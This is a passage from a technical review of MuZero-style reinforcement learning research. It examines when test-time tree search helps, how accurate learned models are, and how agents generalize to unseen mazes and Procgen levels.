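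### Why search helped more here than in the ablation

He et al. also compared complete agents, including their value functions, with and without search at test time. Search made a substantial difference throughout training. This appears to contradict the five-variant ablation by Hamrick et al., where test-time search added only about 10 points to the median score.

One possible reason is that the policy prior had not finished learning, so search could still improve on it. This surely matters early in training, but if it were the only reason, the advantage should fade as the prior catches up. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the advantage persisted even as the searching agents came close to optimal play.

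The way the agents learned and sampled their moves better explains that persistence. In Cart Pole, the searching agent samples its moves from visit counts sharpened by a temperature that ends at 0.25, while the prior learns to imitate the unsharpened counts. If the search splits its visits 60 to 40 between two actions, a prior that imitates it perfectly plays the more visited action 60% of the time, while the searching agent plays it 84% of the time. At the temperature of 0.35 used in Lunar Lander, the searching agent would play it 76% of the time. Hamrick and colleagues' prior learned from the sharpened counts, which should close this gap. He and colleagues plot greedy versions of both policies in an appendix, but their statement that planning helps throughout training refers to sampled actions. The temperature cannot explain the result in Breakout, where it stayed at 1.

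The tasks differ too. Cart Pole is a balancing problem like Acrobot, where search tripled the score in the ablation. He et al. also used very small networks for Cart Pole, with a hidden state of eight numbers and layers of 16 units. Networks this small may not be able to store everything a search can work out.

The value function could also be responsible. When the planning test replaced it with random rollouts, search guided by the prior still beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so the learned model contributed something of its own. In Breakout the advantage disappeared. Any gain from the full search there seems to have come from the value function's estimates, with the model doing little more than supplying the positions to evaluate.

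The same test clears up a second apparent conflict. Replacing the learned model with a simulator raised the ablation agents' median score by only about 2 points, while here the true rules helped a great deal. But Hamrick and colleagues kept the value function, which can make up for a model that is reliable for only a few steps. Without it, as in this test, every prediction about the distant future has to come from the model. The two studies are consistent if MuZero's model is good enough for short lookahead with a good value function and bad at most other things.

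### Looking inside the hidden states

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined the imagined states themselves. The researchers trained agents on MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each hidden state had only four numbers, so they could project the states into three dimensions and plot them. The encoder had arranged the states by how easily the car can get from one to another, although the agents had trained only on rewards and on values and policies derived from them.

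De Vries and colleagues then plotted one successful drive in two ways. For one curve they encoded each real observation, and for the other they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics network to predict the later states. The predicted curve ran through a completely different region of the latent space. MuZero's loss doesn't require the two to match. When they differ, the policy and value networks have to learn the same situation twice, once as the encoder represents it and once as the dynamics network does, and the researchers suspect that this wastes some of the network's ability to generalize.

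A gap between the curves is not an error in itself, because the value network can learn to give correct answers in both regions. A test with a "blindfolded" agent, which received a real observation only every so many steps and otherwise relied on its own predictions, illustrates this. Every version still solved MountainCar with ten steps between observations, although the models had been trained to predict only three steps ahead. One version, trained with an additional loss that pulls imagined states towards encoded ones, succeeded even with 200 steps between observations, the full length of an episode. These results come from a single run per version. The blindfolded agent also follows its own policy, for which He and colleagues found the model most accurate.

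That additional loss made agents learn faster in MountainCar, where reward is rare, but had no clear benefit in Cart Pole. He and colleagues proposed that such losses might help a model generalize when data are limited. *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero* (Popovici, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same university, tested two of them on three Atari games with about two hours of play each. The loss that matched imagined states to encoded states raised scores in some games, but the loss that reconstructed the screen did not. Both were very sensitive to their weight in training. Popovici measured scores but not value errors, so it is unclear whether the losses made the model more accurate for unfamiliar behaviour.

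#### Decoded boards and screens

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) trained a decoder that turns hidden states back into images, and applied it to 9x9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the imagined positions stayed recognisable for many steps but were blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as ghosts and the ball went wrong sooner, and the model became unreliable beyond the five steps it had been trained to predict. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a model can reconstruct images badly and still be good for making decisions.

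Guei and colleagues therefore also tracked the errors in value. They argue that MuZero plays well despite its model's errors because the search averages many estimates, some too high and some too low. In Go, averaging the values along 15 or 30 imagined steps gave a much smaller error than single values did. In Gomoku the errors stopped growing at about 0.2, while in Pong averaging made no difference. The researchers also argue mathematically that the search still converges to the best action if each action's estimate is its true value plus an error, and the average of those errors shrinks to zero as visits accumulate.

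That argument requires the errors to average out, and errors that lean one way do not. Hallak and colleagues found errors of this kind in Atari, in the form of overestimated positions. Guei and colleagues' measurement could not detect such errors, because it compares the value of an imagined state with the network's own value for the real state at that moment. If the value function is too optimistic about both by the same amount, the measured error is zero. The measurement also misses any other error that the model shares with the encoder and value function.

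Their test of larger searches agrees with the earlier budget sweeps. Scores rose with the number of simulations in Go and Gomoku, stayed flat in Pong, where the agent already played perfectly, and fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations. All five agents trained with the decoder, and the Atari agents also used a loss that aligns imagined and encoded states. These agents' models may therefore be somewhat better than a standard MuZero model, although the decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength.

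### From unfamiliar actions to unfamiliar levels

All of these experiments tested agents in the game they had trained on. He et al. drew their test states from the agent's own play and varied only the actions that followed, so they measured how well the model predicts when the policy changes. On an unseen level, the starting state is already unfamiliar, and the model's predictions could be wrong from the first step even when the agent acts as it usually does.

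Guei and colleagues came closest to testing unfamiliar states when they ran their final networks on games from the beginning of training. The decoded images of these states were worse, with blurry stones in the board games and missing bricks and ghosts in the video games, and errors in the imagined steps were generally larger. They call these states out-of-distribution, but the model had trained on such states earlier, and the board or playing field was the same. The errors show how much a network forgets about unskilled play, which may have little to do with how well it represents a maze it has never seen.

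The model could be more or less accurate under a shift in level than under a shift in policy. An agent that trains on many mazes has to turn left and right in a variety of places, so its data cover a wider range of actions than those of an agent that repeats one route. Its model may then be accurate for most short action sequences, even in a new maze. But an agent trained on only five mazes could memorise five routes, and its model would be trained on little else.

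The policy prior's protection is also less certain on a new level. The prior may assign high probability to a turn that was right in a similar-looking training maze. The model may have learned what followed that turn in the old maze, including the cheese at the end, and its predictions would then reinforce the mistake.

The measure from He and colleagues could settle this. An experimenter would take an agent trained on a few mazes, sample states from new mazes, and compute the model's value prediction error both for the actions the agent prefers and for those chosen by an agent trained on the new mazes. A small error on the latter would mean that the model accurately predicts the value of good routes that the prior misses, so search could find them. None of these studies measured this error. Anand and colleagues decoded frames from their Procgen agents' hidden states, but these frames show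 only what the states contain, not how accurate the value predictions are.

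## Search on unseen mazes

Nearly all the experiments so far tested agents on levels like those they had trained on. Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on a small number of mazes and then tested them, with no further training, in mazes they had never seen. More search helped these agents only slightly when they searched with their learned model. It helped more when they searched with the simulator, but they still scored far below agents trained on the test mazes.

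### The set-up

The agents trained on fixed sets of 5, 10 or 100 of the generated 15 by 19 mazes. The agent, ghosts and pills start in random places in every episode. An agent trained on five mazes therefore can't just replay five routes, but it can still memorize the five corridor layouts.

The held-out levels were new mazes from the same generator. The shifted level was the hand-made standard maze, which also gains ghosts more slowly. By the fifth stage of an episode, the standard maze has three ghosts, while a generated maze has 4.5 on average.

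At test time, the agents searched with up to 3,125 simulations per move, more than 300 times the 10 they had used in training. The search ran in the learned model in one arm of the experiment and in the simulator in the other.

Hamrick and colleagues express each score as a fraction of what a directly trained agent achieves, but that agent's training differs between the two kinds of maze. For held-out levels, it trained on an endless supply of generated mazes, so a score of 1 means playing as well as a good generalist. For the shifted level, it trained only on the standard maze, so a score of 1 means matching a specialist, which is a harder standard to meet.

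### The results

| | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more search | very slight gains up to 125 simulations | somewhat larger gains, mostly for agents trained on few mazes |
| Where scores fall | sharply after 125 simulations | by 3,125 simulations |
| Correlation of budget and score, held-out levels | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| Correlation of budget and score, shifted level | −0.54 | +0.33 |

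Each correlation pools 180 scores from agents trained on 5, 10 and 100 mazes. The number of training mazes strongly affects the score, which adds scatter, so the correlation among agents trained on the same number of mazes is probably stronger than the pooled one. The −0.54 also isn't directly comparable with the −0.39 for Minipacman agents on familiar mazes, because that sweep stopped at 625 simulations.

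Hamrick and colleagues report an analysis of variance over 360 scores from agents that searched with a perfect simulator. Converting its test statistics into shares of the total variation gives roughly 49% for the number of training mazes, 15% for the search budget, 8% for their interaction and under 1% for the kind of test maze, with the rest unexplained. These shares depend on the chosen ranges, and the analysis fits a straight line to the logarithm of the budget, so it does not capture the fall in scores at the largest budgets. Still, going from 5 to 100 training mazes accounted for about three times as much variation as a very large increase in search.

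After normalisation, the kind of maze made very little difference. A hand-designed layout with a different number of ghosts posed nearly the same problem as a new maze from the same generator, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the maze being new.

Agents trained on few mazes gained most from searching with the simulator, as one would expect if search corrects mistakes, because these agents make more of them. But search did not correct all the mistakes. With every budget, scores levelled off well below those of directly trained agents, although the search never predicted a wrong position or reward.

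### What the simulator does and does not isolate

Because both arms use the same trained agents, the performance gap between them may seem to isolate the effect of model error. The remaining gap to the directly trained agent would then reflect errors in the value function and the prior.

The learned model is a plausible cause of the early fall in scores. Beyond 125 simulations, scores dropped with the learned model but held up with the simulator. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that compound along longer imagined paths. A larger search budget also weakens the prior's influence. By Grill and colleagues' formula, the penalty for departing from the prior is about a tenth as large at 3,125 simulations as at 10. But this happens with both the learned model and the simulator, so it cannot by itself explain why scores fell so much sooner with the learned model.

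The rest of the subtraction is less reliable, because changing the model also changes which positions the search evaluates. Suppose an agent trained on five mazes comes to a doorway in a new one, and its learned model wrongly predicts a wall. The search never evaluates the cells beyond the doorway, so the value function's errors there have no effect. With the simulator, the search reaches those cells, and the agent may now head for a dead end that the value function overrates. Replacing the learned model can also make value errors matter less. If there is a pill just beyond the doorway, the search collects a real reward and depends less on the value estimate.

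The value function probably also receives different inputs, since the agent presumably has to encode each of the simulator's positions before evaluating it. De Vries and colleagues found that encoded and imagined states for the same situation can lie far apart. The value function may not be equally accurate on both.

A further problem is that the effects of a better model and of better networks do not add up. The following scores are invented to show this:

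| | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and value function from five mazes | 30 | 45 |
| Prior and value function from endless mazes | 100 | 102 |

In this example, the simulator adds 15 points for the poorly trained agent and 2 points for the well-trained one. How much of the 70-point gap is due to the model therefore depends on which part one fixes first. In the real data, too, the simulator helped most where training mazes were few, and it added only about 2 points in the median for the well-trained agents in the earlier budget sweep.

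When the simulator supplies the positions, the prior and the value function can come from different agents, so an experimenter could at least separate their effects. A search could take its prior from an agent trained on five mazes and its value estimates from one trained on thousands, or the reverse. Hamrick and colleagues did not try this, so their result does not show which of the two limits the search.

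They attribute the simulator's own decline at 3,125 simulations to errors in the value function and the prior, and regard it as a milder form of the collapse they saw with breadth-first search. This is likely, but the ghosts' random moves are another possible cause. MuZero's search stores the first outcome of each imagined move and reuses it. If the search with the simulator did the same, it could settle on a path that is safe only because a ghost happened to turn away in the stored outcome, and a larger tree would contain more such paths.

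### How far the result reaches

All 180 scores for the shifted level in each arm come from a single maze. Additional seeds measure how much trained agents differ from one another, but not whether a second hand-made maze would have given the same result.

Because MuZero's model cannot represent the ghosts' random moves, the early fall with the learned model may also be steeper than it would be in a pure navigation task. The game has only four pills and a small grid, so it provides little evidence about levels where the agent must plan over hundreds of steps.

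The simulator arm is a diagnostic, since no deployed agent has the exact rules and full internal state of a level it has just entered. It suggests roughly how much these networks, in this search, could gain from a better model. An agent with only its learned model, as it would have in practice, gained very slightly at up to twelve times the training budget and lost performance beyond that. Anand and colleagues cite this result as a sign that MuZero does not necessarily generalize perfectly on its own, and they chose MuZero as a baseline with room for improvement.

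### If the policy generalizes, is a model needed?

Search with perfect rules did poorly when the value function and the prior did not generalize. But Hamrick and colleagues argue that if both do generalize, the agent can act on them directly, and it is unclear what a model would add. They suggest that building the right assumptions into the policy network and learning suitable abstractions may matter at least as much as learning better models.

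Generalization is rarely all or nothing, and the puzzle arises only if it is. Suppose that in a new maze the prior picks the right corridor at 90% of junctions, and that a route has ten junctions. The agent gets through without a mistake 35% of the time. If search corrects half of the mistakes, that rises to 60%. This prior generalizes well by any ordinary standard, and search still helps. The Minipacman results partly fit this explanation. The simulator raised scores most for agents trained on few mazes, whose networks were poor but evidently still of some use.

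It also matters whether the model generalizes from less data than the value function does. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem about this. Take a family of possible deterministic worlds that share a reward function, and some observed transitions $D$. Let $H_M(D)$ be the optimal value functions of those worlds that are consistent with the transitions. Let $H_B(D)$ be the family's optimal value functions that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation on each transition in $D$, which is roughly what a method that learns values directly can check. Then

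$$H_M(D)\subseteq H_B(D),$$

and for some families the left-hand set is strictly smaller. Learning a model first can therefore rule out more wrong value functions from the same data.

Suppose a maze comes in two versions. In version 1, a conveyor belt at the start carries the agent to a room on the left, and a corridor further on is open. In version 2, the belt leads to a room on the right, and that corridor is closed. Within each version, the two rooms are equally far from the cheese. The agent rides the belt once and ends up on the left. An agent that learns a model can now tell that this is version 1 and that the corridor is open. An agent that only checks values learns nothing from the ride, because the two rooms have the same value, so the value function for version 2 fits the observation just as well.

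The theorem gives no advantage when every transition has to be learned separately, as in a table. The benefit comes entirely from structure shared between parts of the world. Mazes have plenty of this structure because walls block the agent in the same way everywhere.

Young and colleagues tested the idea in 3 by 3 mazes with the goal in one corner. The agents trained on every possible move in mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from the test mazes, which had two. One agent learned action values from the recorded moves. Others learned a model from the same moves and trained their action values on its predictions.

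When the data from the test mazes covered only the path to the goal, the agent without a model failed. It had never seen the alternatives to the right path in those mazes and generalized wrongly from mazes with one wall. The agents with a model succeeded, even when the model predicted only one step at a time. With data from just the cell furthest from the goal, an agent needed to imagine paths of ten steps to succeed.

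With no data from the test mazes, every agent failed to find its way through them, although Young and colleagues report that their model predicted the agent's movements there almost perfectly. The agents used the model only in training, and only from recorded positions, so they never used it in the new mazes. Young and colleagues point out that planning at test time would help, though they did not run that experiment. This is the clearest case against the puzzle, because the model generalizes but the values do not, and the agent can use the model only by searching in the new maze.

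The case has limits. In a 3 by 3 maze, a few steps of lookahead reach the goal, so the search barely needs a value function. The model was also trained to predict the whole next observation. Young and colleagues doubt that MuZero gets the full benefit, because it trains its model only on rewards, values and policies, which constrain the model much less. As they enlarged an open grid with no structure to exploit, the agent with a model fell further behind plain replay of recorded experience.

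### Later tests in new mazes

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the Minipacman test with a newer MuZero agent or with more shifted mazes. In *Finding the Time to Think*, an AlphaZero-style planner plays Pac-Man better the more simulations it runs, but the experiments are about how long to search while the ghosts keep moving. Two studies from 2025 address different parts of the question more directly.

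Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, used a setup much like the simulator arm. Their agent crosses an 8 by 8 grid with two walls, each with a gap at one end. They trained AlphaZero networks on one arrangement of the gaps, moved the gaps, and gave the search the true rules of the changed maze. When both gaps moved to the opposite ends, standard search failed, and larger search budgets hardly helped. Ignoring the policy prior helped in some of the milder changes but still left the agent far behind.

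The network still assigns high values to the cells in front of the old gap, which is now solid wall. Bumping into the wall leaves the agent in place with no penalty except the lost step, so the value estimate falls only through discounting. If the network values that cell at 0.8 and the real detour is worth 0.5, then at the agent's discount of 0.95 an imagined path must contain ten bumps in a row before it looks worse than the detour. The search therefore uses up its simulation budget on paths that bump into the wall.

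Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search in three ways. It no longer repeats a position along one imagined path, it keeps the useful part of its tree from one move to the next, and it drops the exploration bonus so that the tree grows deep. With all three changes, the agent solved the reversed mazes on a small search budget. Without the ban on repeated positions, it scored close to zero at every budget tested and did not find a way around the wall even with a tree of 512 nodes.

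Hamrick and colleagues attributed the gap that remained in Minipacman after the simulator swap to the value function and the prior. But in the grid, the same bad value function led to either failure or near-optimal play, depending on how the search handled it. The search procedure may therefore account for some of the Minipacman gap.

It is hard to guess how much the fix would help elsewhere, because the grid suits it well. Only the agent moves, so a repeated position is easy to recognise and always wasteful. When ghosts also move, the full game state seldom repeats exactly, and a learned model's hidden states may differ even when the position repeats. Tamassia and Böhmer suggest treating states as equal when they are close enough, but did not test this. Their network also receives only the agent's coordinates, so it cannot detect that the gaps have moved, whereas a MuZero agent at least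 sees the new maze.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, studied search on unseen mazes using a learned model and no value function. Their agent is a ball that has to reach a goal in a maze seen from above. They trained the model on recorded random movements from 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts to predict the encoding of the next observation. When tested on new layouts, a planner samples action sequences, predicts their results with the model, and favours those whose predicted states stay closest to the encoding of the goal.

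This planner handled new layouts even after training on only five. The five model-free methods, which learn policies from the same recordings, failed, and they did worse the more the test layouts differed from the training layouts. All the methods could reach 100% success on a single fixed layout, so the maze task itself was not too hard for them. On an easier two-room task with plentiful good data, the planner succeeded 79.6% of the time, while the other methods succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time.

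This learned model carried over to unseen mazes after training on as few layouts as the Minipacman agents had. Several differences may explain it. Sobal and colleagues trained the model directly on how observations change. Their data came from random movement, so it was not sparse for the actions a skilled agent avoids, where He and colleagues found MuZero's model least accurate. The mazes had no ghosts, and the planner received the goal as an image, so it did not need to learn where reward comes from. It used the distance to the goal's encoding in place of a value function.

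The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search. The planner has no policy, so its networks can't be tested without search, and the baselines are different algorithms with different training objectives. Planning took about 100 times as long as acting from a trained policy. The results are averages over three seeds.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) extends this work to longer routes. Its agents trained on 25 layouts and played 20 new ones, with start and goal up to 16 grid cells apart. A planner that works at two time scales did best. A single-level planner also beat the methods without a model, but needed much more computation at test time to match the two-level planner.

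Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared planning at the moment of action with planning that only trains the policy. With modern neural-network versions of both, planning at the moment of action did as well or better, including when agents had to transfer to a changed task. Because they compared whole approaches, their results, like those of the maze studies, are relevant to the puzzle but don't measure what search adds to a fixed MuZero agent.

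Hamrick and colleagues favoured an alternative, a policy with better built-in assumptions. In support, they cite *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), which trained a flexible recurrent network from reward alone, with no explicit model. Such a network can in principle learn its own procedure for approximate planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses a definition of planning at the moment of action that, unlike the usual one in reinforcement learning, does not require an explicit world model. By that definition, a policy that generalizes without a separate model may still be planning, as the Sokoban agent in that study appeared to be.

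## Comparing whole agents on unseen Procgen levels

The maze experiments mostly changed the search in agents that were already trained. In 2021, Anand and colleagues instead compared whole agents on unseen levels of all 16 Procgen games. MuZero beat a closely matched agent that runs no tree search, but almost two-thirds of its lead disappeared once the other agent also learned to predict several steps ahead. In Maze and Heist, which both require navigating a maze, every version of MuZero scored lower than an agent that cannot see the screen.

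### The matched agents

Each agent trained for 30 million frames on 500 hard-mode levels of one game, then played levels outside that set. The MuZero agent used the Reanalyse variant and searched with 50 simulations per move. The comparison agent used Q-learning but shared MuZero's code, network architecture and replay system, so that the learning method would be the main difference.

Anand and colleagues call the rival model-free, but it contains a small model. It splits the estimated return of an action into two predictions,

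$$Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $s'$ is the hidden state that the dynamics network predicts after action $a$. The agent takes the action with the highest total, apart from occasional random moves. This is a one-step lookahead, so the study compares a tree search with a very short search, and no agent in it acts without any lookahead.

To train $V$, the agent adds up real rewards for a few steps and then uses an estimate for the rest:

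$$V_{\text{target}} = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \gamma^3 r_{t+4} + \gamma^4 \max_a Q_\xi(s_{t+5},a)$$

$Q_\xi$ is the same two-part estimate, computed with a target network. Because of the maximum, the target is always computed as if the agent will play the action with the highest estimated value at the end of the five steps. MuZero also uses five steps, but it adds the target network's value of the state it reaches, without maximising over actions.

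A third agent falls between these two. It learns by Q-learning, but its dynamics network is trained to predict five steps ahead, as MuZero's is. It looks only one step ahead when it acts, so training on longer predictions can help it only by improving its networks.

| | Q-learning | Q-learning with a five-step model | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics network trains on | one step | five steps | five steps |
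| Policy prior | none | none | learns from the search |
| Value target ends with | best action's estimated value | best action's estimated value | state's estimated value |
| Agent acts by | one-step lookahead | one-step lookahead | tree search |

One-step lookahead without a policy prior did badly in the Sokoban test by Hamrick and colleagues, where MuZero's value function was inaccurate for positions reached by unusual moves. The Q-learning agents do fairly well with the same procedure, probably because they also use it in training. If they overestimate a move during training, they play it and correct the estimate from the result. MuZero's prior keeps it from playing such moves, so its overestimates can persist.

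### Scores below zero

Zero on Procgen's normalised scale is the score of the masked agent, which trained without seeing the screen, so a negative score means that seeing the level didn't help the agent and may have hurt it. The cheese is the only reward in Maze, so the masked agent's score of 4 out of 10 in hard mode means that it finds the cheese in about 40% of mazes, perhaps because some are very small.

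MuZero scored −0.25 on unseen mazes, or $4 - 0.25\times 6 = 2.5$ raw points, which means it solved about one maze in four. On its training mazes it scored 0.58, or 7.5 points, and solved about three in four. The Q-learning agent scored −0.41 on unseen mazes, which corresponds to solving 15% of them.

An agent that sees a maze can do worse than one that doesn't if it applies what it learned in training to a maze where it doesn't hold. It may go to a spot where the cheese lay in a similar training maze and stay there, like the agent in the overvalued pocket, while an agent that moves at random eventually finds the cheese in a small maze. This is only a plausible explanation, because the study did not record what the agents did in the mazes they failed.

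### How much of the lead belongs to planning

The table gives the mean score over the 16 games. Each score is the median over three training seeds, or five for MuZero with and without the reconstruction loss, an added objective described below.

| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Worst and best seed, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Q-learning with a five-step model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44–0.47 |
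| Q-learning with a five-step model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45–0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.55 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.75 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 |
| MuZero with a self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57–0.64 |

Anand and colleagues also list published scores for agents that trained on 200 million frames. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a policy without a model, reached 0.22 on unseen levels, and the best of the others, which its designers built for this kind of generalization, reached 0.485. MuZero's apparent advantage depends heavily on which of these agents one compares it with:

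| MuZero's lead over | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Q-learning with a five-step model | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| the same agent, with reconstruction in both | 0.09 | 0.03 |

MuZero scores more than twice as high as PPO. Its lead is half as large over an agent with the same architecture and replay system. Adding a five-step model to that agent narrows the gap by another 0.09, so planning accounts for at most 0.05. When both agents use the reconstruction loss, MuZero's lead is 0.03.

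These last two differences are small next to the spread between seeds, which is 0.07 across MuZero's five seeds and 0.21 with reconstruction. The direction of the difference between MuZero and the Q-learning agent with a model is more certain than its size, because MuZero's worst seed (0.48) beat the other agent's best (0.47). If the two agents were equally good, the chance of all five MuZero seeds beating all three of the other agent's seeds would be 1 in 56.

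The average lead is small, but some games also show large differences in both directions. By the per-game scores, MuZero beat the Q-learning agent with a model in 13 games, tied in Heist, and lost badly in Chaser (by 0.44) and FruitBot (by 0.41). Without those two games, its mean lead would be 0.14. When both agents use reconstruction, MuZero's average lead depends on Miner, where it is ahead by 0.74. It is slightly behind on average over the other 15 games.

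MuZero's lead is smaller on unseen levels than on training levels in every row of the table. If search mainly corrected the errors that networks make on new levels, one would expect a larger lead on unseen levels. But the Q-learning agent scored higher on unseen levels than on training levels in several games, including 0.69 against 0.56 in FruitBot, which suggests that its training scores were recorded while it was making random moves to explore. Those moves would lower the scores and exaggerate MuZero's lead on training levels.

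### Three uses of search in one comparison

Anand and colleagues attribute the 0.05 to planning, which they define broadly as some combination of choosing actions with the model, training on simulated data and using losses that depend on the model. MuZero's search serves all three of its functions at once in this study.

None of the agents switches search off only at test time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of test-time search. A policy prior that learned good moves from search during training could account for the whole 0.05. Test-time search could also be worth more than 0.05 if learning from search hurt the agent in other ways. Hamrick and colleagues used five variants to separate the uses of search on other tasks, where both uses in training mattered more in the median task than search at test time.

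Even the remaining 0.05 can't be attributed to search alone. MuZero also has a policy prior, which the Q-learning agents lack, and uses a different value target. It explores by sampling from visit counts, while the Q-learning agents occasionally move at random. Any of these differences could change how an agent plays on new levels. Anand and colleagues also note that very shallow planning, perhaps a single step, might be enough in these games. If so, the Q-learning agents already get most of the benefit from their one-step lookahead, and the comparison understates how much some lookahead helps over none.

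### Maze and Heist

Four games show how differently the agents can fail. All scores are for unseen levels except in the second column.

| Game | MuZero, training levels | MuZero | Q-learning | Q-learning with a model | MuZero with reconstruction | MuZero with a contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.58 | −0.25 | −0.41 | −0.39 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Heist | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
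| FruitBot | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Chaser | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Maze is the clearest failure to generalize. The rules are simple, nothing moves except the mouse, and MuZero solved most of the mazes it had trained on. But even when it searched with its learned model, it did worse than the masked agent on new mazes. Fifty simulations is a small budget for this game, because Procgen gives every game the same 15 actions and a complete tree only two moves deep has 225 leaves. The search therefore relies on the prior to pick the few lines it follows, and the prior may be what fails in a new maze.

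MuZero beat both Q-learning agents in Maze by at least 0.14. It solved 25% of new mazes, while the Q-learning agent with a model solved about 17%, so search may have helped in training or at test time. Anand and colleagues compared all agents on Maze at 27 million frames because some of the runs ended early.

Heist is also set in a maze, where the agent collects keys to open coloured locks and reach a gem. MuZero barely learned the training levels, with a normalised score of 0.13, or about 3 points out of 10, against 2 for the masked agent. Its score of 0.6 points on unseen levels is therefore weak evidence about generalization, because it had not yet learned the skill it would need to transfer. The Q-learning agent with a model and reconstruction was the only agent in the study with a normalised score above zero on unseen Heist levels, at 0.05.

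### FruitBot and Chaser

In FruitBot, a robot steers through gaps in walls, collects fruit and avoids other objects, which cost points. MuZero scored 0.31 and plain Q-learning 0.69. MuZero's score on its training levels was similarly low (0.33), so its poor performance is not specific to new levels.

Anand and colleagues attribute such failures to a poor model, whose errors compound during planning. The FruitBot results fit this explanation. The reconstruction loss, which should improve the model, raised MuZero's score to 0.57. The Q-learning agent with a five-step model scored 0.72, so the model did not hurt an agent that uses it to look only one step ahead.

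The low score on training levels does not show when the harm occurs. A search with a bad model could choose bad moves at test time, and it could also have taught the policy prior bad moves throughout training. Switching search off in the trained agent should raise its score if only the test-time moves were bad, but the score would stay low if the prior had learned bad moves too.

The poor-model explanation fits less well in Chaser, a Procgen game similar to Ms. Pac-Man that was also used to test Equivariant MuZero, a version of MuZero with symmetry built into its networks. MuZero scored 0.24 in Chaser, and Q-learning with a five-step model scored 0.68. Anand and colleagues trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images, without letting the decoder influence the agent. The decoded image showed the player's exact position at the current step but not five imagined steps later.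 When the agent was trained with the reconstruction loss, the decoder could still locate the player several steps ahead.

MuZero with reconstruction scored 0.24, the same as without it, even though its better images look like direct evidence that reconstruction repaired a poor model. A contrastive or self-predictive loss raised the score to 0.89, on training levels as well as unseen ones. Either the contrastive and self-predictive agents learned something about the future that the decoded images don't measure, or they improved a different component, such as the value function. We can't tell which, because the study compared images only for MuZero with and without reconstruction.

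### What the self-supervised losses change

The three added losses all push the dynamics network's predictions towards what the agent really saw next, given the actions it took.

The reconstruction loss trains a decoder to reproduce future screens. A plain average over pixels would let the decoder neglect small objects, since a single enemy covers little of the screen. Anand and colleagues therefore add the largest error at any one pixel:

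$$\mathcal L(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i,j,f}(X_{ijf}-Y_{ijf})^2 + \max_{i,j,f}\,(X_{ijf}-Y_{ijf})^2$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the decoded and real images, $i$ and $j$ are pixel positions, and $f$ is the colour channel. If one pixel in a thousand is completely wrong and the rest are perfect, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 1.

The contrastive loss turns each imagined state into a vector of 256 numbers, rather than an image, and trains the network to recognise the vector of the real future frame among vectors from other frames. The self-predictive loss only pulls the predicted vector towards the real one, without comparing it with vectors from other frames.

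These losses change the encoder and the dynamics network, which both feed the prior and the value function, so a better score does not show that search became more useful. The reconstruction results suggest that most of the gain does not come from search. Reconstruction raised the score of the Q-learning agent with a model, which does no tree search, by 0.09, from 0.45 to 0.54, and that of MuZero by 0.07. The study did not add the two losses with the best results, contrastive and self-predictive, to a Q-learning agent, so the same comparison is not available for them.

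The gains are also concentrated in a few games. The contrastive loss raised MuZero's mean score by 0.13, with about two-thirds of the gain from Chaser and Plunder, where the score went from 0.17 to 0.94. In Dodgeball, the same loss cut the score from 0.77 to 0.29. Neither the contrastive nor the self-predictive loss improved scores on unseen Maze levels, and reconstruction improved them only slightly.

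Anand and colleagues compared agents that did equally well on their training levels, to check whether some agents scored better on unseen levels only because they had learned the game better overall. The agents with a self-supervised loss generally still did better on unseen levels. The contrastive agent also reached plain MuZero's final score with a third of the frames.

Results differed on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. With unseen goal positions, MuZero succeeded every time and the Q-learning agent at least 97.5% of the time, which left planning little room to help. On entirely new tasks after training on ten others, MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time and Q-learning 6.8%, and no self-supervised loss raised MuZero's success rate. Unlike new maze layouts, new tasks change the reward function, so a model that predicts movements well may still predict reward poorly.

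### The number of training levels

Anand and colleagues varied the number of training levels from ten to unlimited. The table shows scores on unseen levels, with plain MuZero's training score for comparison.

| Training levels | MuZero, training score | MuZero | With contrastive loss | With reconstruction | With self-predictive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
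| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
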